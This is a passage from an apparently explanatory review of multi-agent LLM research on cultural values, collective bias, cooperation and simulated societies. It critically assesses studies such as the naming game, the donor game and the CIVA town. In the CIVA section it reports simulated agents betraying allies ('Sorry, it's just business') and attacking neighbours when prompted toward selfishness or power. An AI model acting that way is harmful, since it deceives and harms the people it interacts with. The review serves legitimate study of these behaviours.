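Xu and colleagues found that diversity fell after one round in all six systems they tested, by 1.27 points on average, while alignment generally rose by a much smaller amount. The fall in diversity was the opposite of the effect described by social identity theory, their starting point, which suggests that contact with outsiders can make people emphasise what sets their own group apart. Over five rounds, some systems stayed at the new level of diversity, many lost more, and none returned to where it began. Alignment showed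 no consistent trend over the same rounds.

If exposure had no effect, diversity would fall in all six cases by chance only once in 64 experiments. Whether the agents' values converged is less clear, because seeing four earlier answers may simply make an agent's own answer less random. Suppose a group has a diversity of 30, including a noise score of 12. If exposure reduced the noise score to 8 and left the cultural differences untouched, diversity would fall by about 1.4, to 28.6, slightly more than the average fall in the experiment. Less noise would also bring the agents a little closer to their countries. Repeating the noise check under exposure would test this explanation, as would a second round in which agents answer again without seeing anything new.

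A loss of diversity would not by itself make the agents unlike people. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence*, a paper on human and simulated groups, notes that social influence tends to reduce the diversity of opinion among people too. To find out whether the agents conform more than people do, researchers would need to show people from the five countries one another's answers.

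### Voting on public projects

Only the participatory budgeting part of *Beyond Alignment* records a collective result instead of answers about values. In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write 13 projects, one for each value dimension of the World Values Survey. The projects include a religious heritage festival, a network of safety cameras, a green energy programme and language centres for immigrants.

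Each agent voted 20 times and chose four projects each time, so a group of five cast 5 × 20 × 4 = 400 votes. If the agents always agreed, four projects would get 100 votes each. If the votes were spread evenly, each project would get about 31.

From the 11,628 possible groups, the researchers selected the least and most diverse. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the backbone, the high-diversity group spread its votes much more widely than the low-diversity group, which concentrated them on a few projects. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern.

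However, the two groups consist of different cultures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity. Suppose the low-diversity group represented Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and the other group five countries with little in common. People from the five English-speaking countries might also agree on what to fund. Their agents' narrow vote would then accurately reflect those countries rather than show that the agents were too alike. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the results descriptive.

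A better comparison was already possible with the 1.89 million mixtures, which all represent the same five countries but differ in diversity. It would match many high-diversity mixtures with many low-diversity ones on alignment, then compare their votes. If the more diverse mixtures still supported a wider range of projects, differences in nationality could not be the reason. Repeating the vote 20 times can't replace this comparison because it adds no new groups.

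The task is also close to the survey that the researchers used to select the groups, so the test shows only that differences in survey answers carry over to a similar choice between projects. The agents saw which value dimension each project came from, and the researchers instructed them to vote according to their culture's typical priorities. Agents that disagree about religion in the survey, for example, will probably disagree about a religious festival.

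Raising a model's temperature can also make its votes more varied without making them more like human votes. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 with 180 university students who had voted on 24 projects for Zurich. Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the average dissimilarity between its votes from 0.44 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means no projects in common. Agreement with the students' ranking of the projects hardly changed, from 0.39 to 0.37, where 1 is an identical ranking.

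Personas built from the students' stated preferences raised that agreement to 0.54. But GPT-4 then favoured projects in its own district and preferred category more than the students did. The students gave roughly half their votes to other projects. Agents with national personas might similarly pick whatever seems most typical of their country, which would make a multicultural group look more divided than the people it represents. Yang and colleagues also found that reordering or renumbering the projects changed the outcome. *Beyond Alignment* reports no such check, and its prompt gives projects 2, 5, 8 and 11 as a sample answer, which could draw votes to those projects.

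The vote doesn't fit fully into either row of the two-by-two grid, because the 400 votes form a joint result but each agent votes without seeing the others' choices. The experiment therefore can't detect a collective bias that appears only when agents interact. It also has no rule for allocating the money. Under a rule that funded the four most popular projects, for example, both groups would fund four projects, however widely they had spread their votes.

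### Scoring a negotiated agreement

An earlier study, *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used an outcome measure for interacting groups, scoring the agreements that agents negotiated. It trained eight agents on survey data from Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand, then had them negotiate in pairs on 457 divisive topics. Each agent began with a set of principles weighted by importance. In every round, an algorithm adjusted the weights until neither agent could do better by changing only its own (a Nash equilibrium), and each agent could then propose a new principle. Proposals earned credit for staying close to the agent's original position, resembling the other side's principles, and being new.

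Zhang and colleagues scored the agreements in two ways. The first, acceptance, tracks whether the two sides' positions became closer, using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The second is the share of Schwartz's ten values on which an agent's final position matches its initial one. Acceptance averaged 84 per cent over seven pairs of countries, compared with 39 and 41 per cent for two simpler procedures, one of them a debate. The agents kept 56 per cent of their values, compared with 50 per cent.

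As printed, the formula for the acceptance figure divides the final gap between the sides by the initial one, so a higher score would mean that less of the gap had closed. The paper treats higher scores as better, so it presumably reports the share of the gap that closed. If the printed formula is right, the ranking of the three procedures is reversed. The advantage in keeping values is little more than half a value out of ten. The equilibrium doesn't guarantee a fair agreement, because a deal that neither party can improve alone can still be one-sided.

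A plot of the negotiations between the American and Thai agents gives more direct evidence on fairness. The debates tended to end near the American agent's starting position, while the negotiated agreements were about equally far from both agents' starting positions. The study has no record of what human negotiators from the two countries would agree on, so it does not show whether people from either country would accept these agreements.

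The negotiation framework rewards convergence, which *Beyond Alignment* counts as a loss. Either approach can be reasonable, depending on the system's purpose. A panel of agents meant to show a ministry the range of public opinion should keep its disagreements, while agents drafting a joint statement for two governments have to settle some of theirs. In either case, researchers should measure how diverse the agents are before they interact. Agents that start out nearly identical will agree quickly, and their agreement is little evidence of how well a procedure reconciles different cultures.

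## Group results that tests of single agents do not predict

In several experiments, groups of agents reached results that were not apparent from each agent's answers before they interacted. How unpredictable this makes groups depends on how thoroughly researchers test the single agent.

### How a convention forms

A convention is an arbitrary practice that a group shares, such as greeting people with a handshake instead of a bow. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses the naming game to study how conventions form. At each step, the software picks two of 24 agents at random, and each names a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ.

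Each agent's prompt lists its last five encounters, including the letter each player chose and the points scored. The prompt describes a long game against a single "Player 2" and does not mention a population. The agents therefore have a reason to match their partner but no reason to seek agreement across the whole group.

Even so, all 24 agents came to use the same letter. With ten letters to choose from, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 15 rounds to do this, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter.

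In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, Ashery and colleagues compared the letters that 40 separate populations settled on with those that single agents chose before any encounter.

| Model | Single agents that chose M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

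None of the single-agent figures differs significantly from an even split, yet the Llama populations nearly always chose M. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. Llama 3's single agents leaned slightly towards Q, so a tiny initial preference for M can't explain its result. The evidence for Claude is weaker, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

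### Where the bias comes from

After one encounter, Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated their letter if it had matched their partner's and switched to their partner's letter if it hadn't. If they always did this, no convention could form, because mismatched agents would only swap letters and the number of agents using M would never change. That number changes only when one agent in a mismatched pair switches and the other doesn't.

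This starts to happen after a second mismatch. In the following invented sequence, two of the four agents start with Q and two with M. Agent 1 first meets agent 2, and agent 3 meets agent 4. Then agent 1 meets agent 4, and agent 2 meets agent 3. The last row shows the probabilities that Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 agents with these histories.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
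|---|---|---|---|---|
| First encounter | Q | M | Q | M |
| Second encounter | M | Q | M | Q |
| Chance of choosing M next | 55% | 85% | 55% | 85% |

Each of the four agents has now failed twice and used each letter once. Agent 2 switches from Q to M 85 per cent of the time, but agent 1 switches from M to Q only 45 per cent of the time. They would be equally likely to switch if the model treated the letters alike. If these two agents meet next, the probability that both choose M is 0.55 × 0.85, or about 47 per cent, and the probability that both choose Q is about 7 per cent. A match makes both agents repeat their letter, so M is likely to spread.

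An agent with an empty memory shows none of this, because the model's preference for M depends on the agent's past interactions. The preference can be strong enough to undo an existing convention. When Ashery and colleagues filled the memory of every Llama 3.1 agent with successful uses of Q, the population still moved to M.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the naming game may have been in the models' training data, so the models could be reproducing the convergence expected of players. This might explain the agreement, but it is harder to see how it would explain a preference for M over Q. Ashery and colleagues respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the strength and direction of the bias vary between models. Llama 3 populations also developed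 biases when the team replaced the letters with random six-character strings, which are unlikely to have appeared in the training data.

### Socially loaded words and larger groups

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) repeated the game with eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", because letters have no social meaning. In groups of 24 agents, run with four models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, interaction sometimes strengthened an individual preference, sometimes created one among neutral agents and sometimes reversed one. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents from all four models behaved almost identically. In groups, however, GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his", while agents from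 the other two models converged on "her".

The agents earned points for saying the same word, whatever it meant, so the game measures which word they settle on to coordinate. The results are therefore not evidence of attitudes towards women or gay people.

Group size also affected which word won. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of populations that settled on "African" rose from 63 per cent in the smallest groups shown to 100 per cent in the largest. A few early coincidences can lead a small group to settle on either word, but in a large group they average out, and small asymmetries in how agents react to their histories decide the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a result from five agents may not hold for fifty.

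### A better test of the single agent

Flint and colleagues measured the probability of each word for every possible memory a single agent could have, then simulated the groups by drawing from these stored probabilities, which avoided running thousands of models. The simulations agreed closely with groups of real model-driven agents. Researchers could therefore predict the group's behaviour from one agent, provided that they tested it with the histories it would acquire in the group.

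Baumann and Starnini (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different task in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They placed 1,000 agents, driven by a small Mistral model, in simulated social networks. Each agent saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and decided whether to share it. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it. When 20 of 100 had shared it, which is the same proportion, the probability was between 20 and 94 per cent, depending on the post.

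Predictions that ignored the number of contacts could be badly wrong about how far a post would spread. Predictions from single-agent tests that varied both the number of contacts and how many of them had shared the post matched the full simulations well. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and these two numbers, so Baumann and Starnini could measure everything that influenced a decision. An open conversation has far too many possible histories to test one by one.

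A survey of cultural values resembles the test with an empty memory. A model might give the same answer about obedience for a Korean and a Danish persona in a survey, but respond differently for each after two other agents have contradicted it.

### Ten generations of donors

The naming game rewards agreement, so an agent gives up nothing by cooperating. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses the donor game, in which an agent cooperates by giving away some of its own units. Twelve agents running on the same backbone model start with 10 units each. In every round, the software pairs them, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives double that amount. As in a public goods game, everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent gains more by keeping its units.

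No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect its recipient to give anything back. But the donor sees what share the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what share the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before, and so on for up to three steps. A donor can therefore benefit from being generous only through its reputation with later donors.

Vallinder and Hughes ran a game over ten generations of agents, five times for each of three models from 2024. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents in each generation survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies and joined the next game.

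Average wealth at the end of the game rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o, though only slightly in absolute terms. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and several runs improved before cooperation collapsed. The written strategies also changed. One Claude agent in the first generation opened with a donation of 40 per cent, and one in the tenth opened with 62 per cent. For GPT-4o, the opening donation in the corresponding examples fell from 20 to 6 per cent.

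Final wealth exaggerates differences in generosity because gains compound. Average final wealth would be 30,720 units if every donor gave everything, about 394 if every donor gave half, and about 259 if every donor gave 45 per cent. Giving five percentage points less can therefore cut final wealth by a third, so the share that agents give is a better measure of how cooperative they are.

Vallinder and Hughes describe Claude as generating cooperation reliably, but two of its five runs failed. In those two, the first generation gave 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation grows only if it starts above some level. This is plausible, but five runs are weak evidence for it, because even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the three successful runs were also the three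 with the most generous first generations.

Letting donors pay to reduce a recipient's wealth widened the gap between models. Claude's agents hardly ever did this and became richer on average, while Gemini's did it in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

### Selection or rewriting?

Cooperation could rise over the generations because generous agents become richer and pass on their strategies, or because a model tends to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one. Suppose the agents that survive are no more generous than the agents that are removed, but each new agent adds four percentage points to the donation in the strategies it reads. Half the population is new in each generation, so the average donation rises by two points per generation, or 18 points by the tenth, without any selection for generosity.

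Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors, as one would expect from a bias in rewriting. The survivors were more generous than the dropped agents in only six generations, not much more often than expected by chance.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of the donor game and shows how to test for such a bias. In its experiment, twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. New agents replace those that go bankrupt, using rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts. One market fines agents for wrong answers, and another charges them for every token they write. In a neutral condition, agents earn and pay nothing. Each round, the software removes two agents at random and replaces them with new ones,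 using rewritten versions of randomly chosen agents' prompts. Any steady trend in this condition must come from the rewriting.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% |

The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but with only ten runs it could well be real. It was half as large as the rise in the market with fines. Without the neutral condition, a researcher would have credited the market's entire rise to selection. The comparison probably overstates the effect of rewriting, because the neutral condition replaced two agents per round and the market with fines replaced only 0.74. The fall in accuracy in the other market is clearer evidence of selection, since accuracy rose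 in the neutral condition.

These results do not show how much of the trend in the donor game came from rewriting. To find out, researchers could repeat the donor game and choose the survivors by lot. They would also have to change the prompt, which tells new agents that the strategies come from the best-performing half and lists their scores. A model might write a more generous strategy simply because the prompt presents the examples as successful.

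### Moral judgments in pairs and triads

Agents can also judge differently in a group than alone within a single conversation. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, on moral dilemmas, both alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model. Many of the dilemmas involve harming one person to save several. Each agent rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 7. Groups had six rounds of discussion to seek a consensus, and then each agent gave a final rating in private.

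In personal dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing him, groups rated the harmful action as more acceptable than lone agents did. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. If a lone agent gave a rating of 5 or more in 40 per cent of cases, agents in a group would do so in about 55 per cent. All six models showed this shift, though for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, for example by flipping a switch.

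One published discussion shows how this can happen. Two agents consider a dilemma in which a parent in wartime must hand over one child for fatal experiments or lose both. The first agent rates handing over a child at 2, and the second rates it at 3. The ratings then rise to 4 and 5 and stay at 5, as each agent praises the other's reasoning and adds another excuse for the parent.

The shift may come from longer deliberation rather than from the group. Lone agents answered once, while agents in groups read several rounds of argument before answering. If a lone agent revised its own answer six times and the answer shifted as far as the groups' answers did, longer deliberation would be the cause.

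Human groups show a similar shift, apparently because people pay more attention to consequences when they decide together. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models' reasons differ, but their evidence for what those reasons are is inconsistent. They write that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but in their table of results, impartiality fell for five of the six models. Acceptance of direct harm rose for five of the six. Whatever the reasons, a questionnaire given to a single agent would not have detected the shift.

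### Debating cultural norms

The naming game, the donor game and the moral dilemmas show that groups of agents can behave differently from their members tested alone, but none of them measures alignment with a culture. In the naming game, a preference for the letter M is no closer to Brazilian values than to Japanese ones. The donor game includes no data on what people in any particular society would give, and the moral dilemmas compare agents with human groups in general rather than with people from a particular culture.

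*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tests LLM agents against a cultural standard. It uses about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Each story comes with a country, a relevant norm and a correct label for whether the characters follow the norm, break it or do neither. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work based on interviews with members of the communities it describes.

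In each debate, two small open-weight models judge the story separately, comment on each other's judgment and then decide again. If they still disagree, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, reads the debate and chooses the answer. Ki and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The averages for single small models, and for the debaters before Gemma's decision, are calculated from the published scores.

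| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One small model, without the norm | 48.6% |
| One small model, with the norm | 66.9% |
| One small model, after reflecting on its answer | 68.9% |
| Two small models after debate, before the judge decides | 71.7% |
| Debate with the judge's decision | 76.3% |
| The judge model alone, with the norm | 79.2% |

Debate helped small models more than reflection did. The larger model did better answering alone than judging an average debate, though the best pairs, at 79.7 per cent, matched its result alone. A developer who can run the larger model would therefore usually do better to ask it directly.

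Ki and colleagues report that the share of stories on which both debaters were right rose from 29.5 to 63.7 per cent during the debate. That rise overstates the benefit of debating, because the debaters' first answers were unusually poor. Judging from the published averages, both members of a pair were right about 52 per cent of the time when the same models answered alone. The debate procedure seems to have made the first answers worse before the discussion improved them.

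A model's accuracy when it answered alone was a poor guide to the accuracy of its debates, so choosing the two models that scored best alone would not have produced the best pair. Yi-1.5 had the highest score of the seven models alone, at 70.7 per cent, but its debates with Aya-23 ended at 69.9 per cent. Alone, Gemma 2 9B scored slightly lower than Yi, but its debates with Aya ended at 79.7 per cent.

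Ki and colleagues also tested whether debate made accuracy more equal between cultures. They divided the accuracy for each of eight cultural regions by the accuracy for English-speaking countries. The average ratio was 0.905 for single models without the norm, 0.960 for single models with it, 0.969 after reflection and 0.972 after debate. Supplying the norm made a larger difference than reflection or debate. Most of the small improvement after that came from having the models reconsider their answers, which a single model can do.

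The prompt included the norm in every debate, so the experiment measures whether models can apply a rule of etiquette they have just read, not whether they know the rule or how much weight they would give it against other considerations. The agents also had no cultural personas. A closer test of cultural alignment would withhold the norm and ask what a person in the story's country should do when politeness conflicts with another value, such as honesty. It would then compare the group's answers with those of people from that country who had discussed the same case.

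## Changing the values of a simulated community

Researchers can test whether values affect an outcome by setting the values themselves and observing the result. In April 2026, a team did this for all ten of Schwartz's values in CIVA, a simulated town. The main outcome was how many residents survived.

### How the town works

The town starts with three factories and 25 residents, all driven by GPT-4o. Each resident has 7 to 9 units of cash and must spend about 1 unit a day to live, so it can survive for about a week without income. Workers at a factory share its output equally. A factory with few workers is inefficient, and an extra worker helps most when there are about six, so residents have to gather at factories in groups without all choosing the same one.

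Each day the residents look around, exchange messages of up to 20 words and choose one main action:

- join, keep or switch a factory;
- pay to raise a new resident, who later sends back a share of its wages;
- pay 1 unit to explore the town;
- do nothing.

They can also give cash to another resident, attack one, or propose that their factory take over another. The chance that an attack succeeds is a logistic function of the difference in cash. It is 50 per cent when both residents have the same amount and 88 per cent when the attacker has 2 units more. A successful attack eliminates the victim and transfers its cash to the attacker, while a failed one costs nothing.

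Together, the factories can produce at most 25 units a day, just enough for about 25 residents. The town can't support many more than that for long, however well the residents treat one another.

The survival score is the average, over all days, of the number of residents alive divided by the number at the start. If the population is 25, 20, 15 and 10 over four days, the score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 4, or 0.70. A town with 25, 25, 20 and 0 residents also scores 0.70, even though all its residents are dead by the fourth day. New residents count too, so a town where new residents replace murdered ones can score as high as a peaceful town.

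### Strengthening or removing a value

The CIVA team changed a value by adding a few sentences to every resident's prompt. For each value, one version strengthened it and another was meant to remove it. The team gave the model two questionnaires, three times each, to check whether the prompts had worked. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings on one of them, a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire rated from 1 to 6, alongside the effect in the town.

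| Value | No value prompt | Strengthened | Removed | Effect of the value on the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.48 | 5.93 | 1.21 | Supported it |
| Security | 4.98 | 5.96 | 1.17 | Supported it |
| Power | 3.19 | 5.97 | 1.11 | Reduced it |
| Tradition | 3.69 | 5.89 | 1.11 | Reduced it |
| Conformity | 4.82 | 5.97 | 1.14 | Almost none |

The prompts moved the ratings nearly as far as the scale allows. But the outcome study relies on direct questioning, in which a model may simply repeat its prompt. The model also answered the questionnaires outside the town, so the ratings don't show that residents expressed these values in conversation. Many of Atif and colleagues' agents failed to do so.

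A second check was less successful than the team suggests. Schwartz's theory predicts that strengthening one value should raise its neighbours on the circle and lower its opposites. Between 47% and 51% of related values moved in the predicted direction, a share the team describes as high. The share would be about 50% if each value were equally likely to move either way. So the prompts reliably changed the value they named, but their effects on other values were close to unpredictable and could also have influenced the town. The team acknowledges that its prompts may not change one value at a time.

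The term "removing" a value is also slightly misleading, because the prompts replace the value with something like its opposite. The prompt that removes power instructs residents to value equality and fairness, and the one that removes tradition instructs them to prefer innovation and reform. The prompt that removes benevolence instructs them to be indifferent to others and focus on their own advantage, so a town "without benevolence" is a town of deliberately selfish residents.

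### What happened to the town

Removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly, and strengthening either one stabilized it. Strengthening power or stimulation (the desire for novelty and excitement) kept the population low. Removing tradition produced a brief boom before the population settled.

The residents' messages and decisions suggest how this happened. When benevolence was strengthened, residents exchanged small gifts and built lasting ties. When it was removed, one resident sent another a gift to strengthen their alliance and later attacked them, with the message "Sorry, it's just business." In a town that valued power, a resident invited a neighbour to join an attack on someone else, then attacked the neighbour. Traditional residents weren't violent, but they kept to their existing ties and were slow to accept newcomers, which limited growth.

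Some of power's effect may come from the wording of the prompts. The background in every prompt says that cash increases a resident's strength in attacks, and the power prompt describes residents as "believing strength defines respect and survival". Together, these statements come close to recommending an attack. The general instructions also tell residents, in capital letters, not to act out of character. This prompting is hard to reconcile with the team's claims that the behaviour is autonomous and that its method excludes role-playing instructions.

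The conformity result is the most useful one for choosing an outcome measure. The questionnaire ratings for the two conformity prompts were almost five points apart, but the survival scores hardly differed. The town has no rulers, laws or customs, so a resident who wants to obey authority has none to obey. A town with a council might have given a different result. The comparison is also between strengthening conformity and removing it, so it would miss an effect if both changes helped the town or both harmed it.

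A near-zero effect of conformity as a value is little evidence about the effect of following the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, argue that majority-following can lead a population of individually aligned agents into a misaligned state. An agent could copy its neighbours whether or not its prompt describes obedience as good.

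Without a prompt, GPT-4o already rated benevolence 5.48 out of 6, so the questionnaire could barely register an increase. In the simulated town, however, the survival score nearly doubled when the team raised the share of residents with the benevolence prompt from 75 to 100 per cent. A change that a questionnaire barely detects can therefore affect an outcome in the town, although part of the effect may come from the prompt's advice to help others.

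### How many residents need the value

In the prevalence experiment, the CIVA team gave a value prompt to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of residents. It tested benevolence, tradition and power in both directions, starting with 15 residents instead of 25. For most of these prompts, the score changed in uneven steps. In the main results, it changed abruptly near 25 per cent for removing benevolence and near 75 per cent for strengthening power.

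If such thresholds are real, they limit what an outcome can measure. Suppose 5 per cent of people in one country and 20 per cent in another put power above everything else. Both simulated towns might do equally well, because both are below the threshold. Two countries at 65 and 80 per cent, also 15 points apart, might end up with very different towns. A researcher who tested only one pair would conclude that the outcome is either insensitive or extremely sensitive to power, depending on the pair.

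The exact positions are doubtful, though. With five levels, the experiment can only place a change within a range of 25 percentage points. Also, according to the appendix, the abrupt changes for benevolence and tradition occur around 50 per cent, and the score for strengthened power is close to zero at about the same level, which would leave little room for a further drop at 75 per cent.

Chance alone could produce some of the jumps, since each level had only three runs. If every town had a 50 per cent chance of collapsing, whatever its residents valued, the number of collapses at two neighbouring levels would differ by at least two in 22 per cent of comparisons. Six prompts with four steps each give 24 comparisons, so chance would produce about five such jumps on average. The number of residents with the value may also vary. If the software assigns the prompt to each resident separately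 with a probability of 25 per cent, one town of 15 could easily have two such residents and another six.

More runs would settle much of this at a modest price. The team's 312 simulations cost about $3,700, or $12 each, so twenty runs at each of the five levels would cost roughly $1,200 per prompt.

### A different outcome, a different verdict

Strengthening tradition harmed the town only when judged by population. The team had GPT-5 read the residents' logs and count acts of cooperation and betrayal. With stronger tradition, cooperation's share of these acts rose from 0.9 to 1.0. Equality of cash holdings also rose, from 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means that everyone has the same amount. If the town were judged by fairness, tradition would count among the values that support a community.

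Output per resident gives another ranking. It fell from 1.3 to 1.2 units when benevolence was stronger and rose when power was stronger. The team takes this as evidence about productivity, but population size could explain it. If the town produces its maximum of 25 units, output per resident is about 1.3 with 19 residents and about 1.2 with 21, so keeping two more people alive would look like a loss of productivity.

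With four or five outcomes available, a researcher who chose one after seeing the results could make almost any value look good or bad.

### Why survival does not reveal values

A simulated town's decline doesn't by itself reveal what its residents value, since CIVA offers at least two explanations involving nearly opposite values. In towns without the value of benevolence, residents exploit and kill one another. In towns without the value of power, the logs show residents so committed to equality that they have little incentive to expand, and the population keeps declining.

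The researchers' measure of stability supports the same conclusion. They estimated how much the population would grow or shrink the next day from each population size. The town tends to return to an upper size and to collapse if it falls below a lower one, so the gap between the two is roughly the number of residents it can lose and still recover. The gap was 19.0 without any value prompt. When half the residents had a prompt, it fell to 5.4 if the prompt removed benevolence, making them selfish, and to 11.2 if it removed power, making them egalitarian, but rose to 21.4 if it removed tradition.

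*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) notes that different rules can produce similar group patterns in simulations, so reproducing a pattern does not establish what caused it. A formal version of this problem appears in research on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that infinitely many sets of goals may fit the same behaviour in a fixed environment, but observing the agent in other environments can remove part of the ambiguity. In CIVA, researchers could make cash plentiful. The egalitarian town should then stop shrinking, since nobody would need to expand anything, while selfish residents might keep attacking one another.

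That remedy has a limit. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that behaviour can't reveal what an agent wants without assumptions about how it plans, and that observing it in many tasks doesn't necessarily help. A resident who gives away its last unit of cash and starves may be very generous, or it may have miscounted, as language models sometimes do. To infer the residents' values from what happens to the town, an experimenter would have to show separately that they understand its economy.

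CIVA's experimenters chose the values, so they can still study how those values affect the town. But they can't run the town with an unknown model and infer the model's values from a score of 0.70.

### Survival and cultural alignment

A town's survival does not show that it is aligned with any culture. Valuing tradition reduced CIVA's population, but many societies prize tradition. A developer who adjusted a system to maximise the survival score would remove tradition from its agents' values, making them less like those societies. A faithfully simulated traditional community might well grow slowly.

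The experiment also doesn't compare cultures. It moves one value at a time to the end of the scale, from about 6 to about 1. Differences between countries involve several values at once and are bound to be much smaller, because a country's average combines the scores of people who disagree. An outcome that responds to a five-point change in benevolence may not respond to a half-point change.

Volunteers from several countries could provide a human benchmark by playing the town as an online game with the same rules, for real money. Researchers could then give the agents the values those volunteers report and compare the human and agent towns, including how often residents give, attack and accept newcomers.

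### Other models and other worlds

The CIVA team repeated the main experiments with Mistral Medium 3 and found similar patterns, including uneven responses to prevalence. The absolute scores differed, and the team warns that the thresholds for collapse depend on the model. The team also tested a larger town of 100 residents, raising the maximum output to 100 units to keep resources per person as scarce as before. Benevolence again supported the population and removing it led to decline, but this test covered only one value, with three runs for each prompt.

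Scarcity may matter more than size. The team designed CIVA as a stress test and acknowledges that scarce resources make cooperative values more important, so the results may not apply to a rich or well-governed society.

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), an independent simulation, supports this caution. It placed agents in a prehistoric hunter-gatherer society. Some cared only about themselves, some about their kin, some about anyone who returned the concern, and some about everyone. Children inherited their parents' type, and the simulation tracked which types survived in 20 runs over four settings. Selfish agents did badly, which fits the CIVA results, and the two types with the widest concern had the most stable outcomes. But the most successful type changed with the setting. The settings differed in, for example, whether agents could see one another's moral type and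 how often they could talk before acting. Zhou and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to the effort of judging others' morals. The same values can thus lead to different outcomes when only the surroundings change.

### Communities with mixed values

In CIVA, either most residents shared one value prompt or half of them did. *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared communities whose members held the same kind of value, communities whose values covered the whole Schwartz circle, and communities with no assigned values. The communities had 4, 10 or 30 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B.

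The agents got their values less directly than CIVA's residents. A model wrote stories that expressed particular values through ethical dilemmas, and the agents reflected on a story and said which of their own values it revealed. After talking freely for 25 rounds, each agent proposed two rules for the community. The researchers sorted the rules into three types named after political philosophers. Rousseauian rules stress harmony and inclusion, Lockean rules stress individual rights and fair procedures, and Hobbesian rules stress hierarchy and order.

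When agents had no assigned values, nearly 90 per cent of the top-rated rules were Rousseauian. When they had assigned values, 80.3 per cent were Rousseauian and 15.7 per cent were Lockean. A community of 30 agents proposes 60 rules, so a difference of ten percentage points would be about six rules. Agents who valued power or security leaned more towards Hobbesian rules. Those who valued benevolence, universalism or hedonism favoured Rousseauian ones, so here too, favouring such rules does not show which of these values an agent held. A proposed rule is also still a statement about values, and nobody had to live under these constitutions.

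Huang and colleagues conclude that diversity improves collective behaviour, with diminishing returns. Balanced communities had the highest scores on an index of conversational depth, rule quality and resilience, followed by uniform communities and those without values. The paper doesn't define the index precisely enough to judge the size of these differences. It reports that the benefits level off beyond roughly 30 agents, but tested no community larger than 30. According to the abstract, extreme diversity causes instability, but the results describe the most diverse communities as the best.

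The researchers call the study exploratory, but it compares uniform and balanced communities, which CIVA does not, and the two designs would combine well. Experimenters could fill a CIVA town with benevolent, traditional and power-seeking residents in the proportions found in a national survey, then change those proportions to match another country's. If this hardly affected whether the town survived, survival would be a poor measure of the cultural difference between the two countries, even if it changes greatly when every resident values only power.

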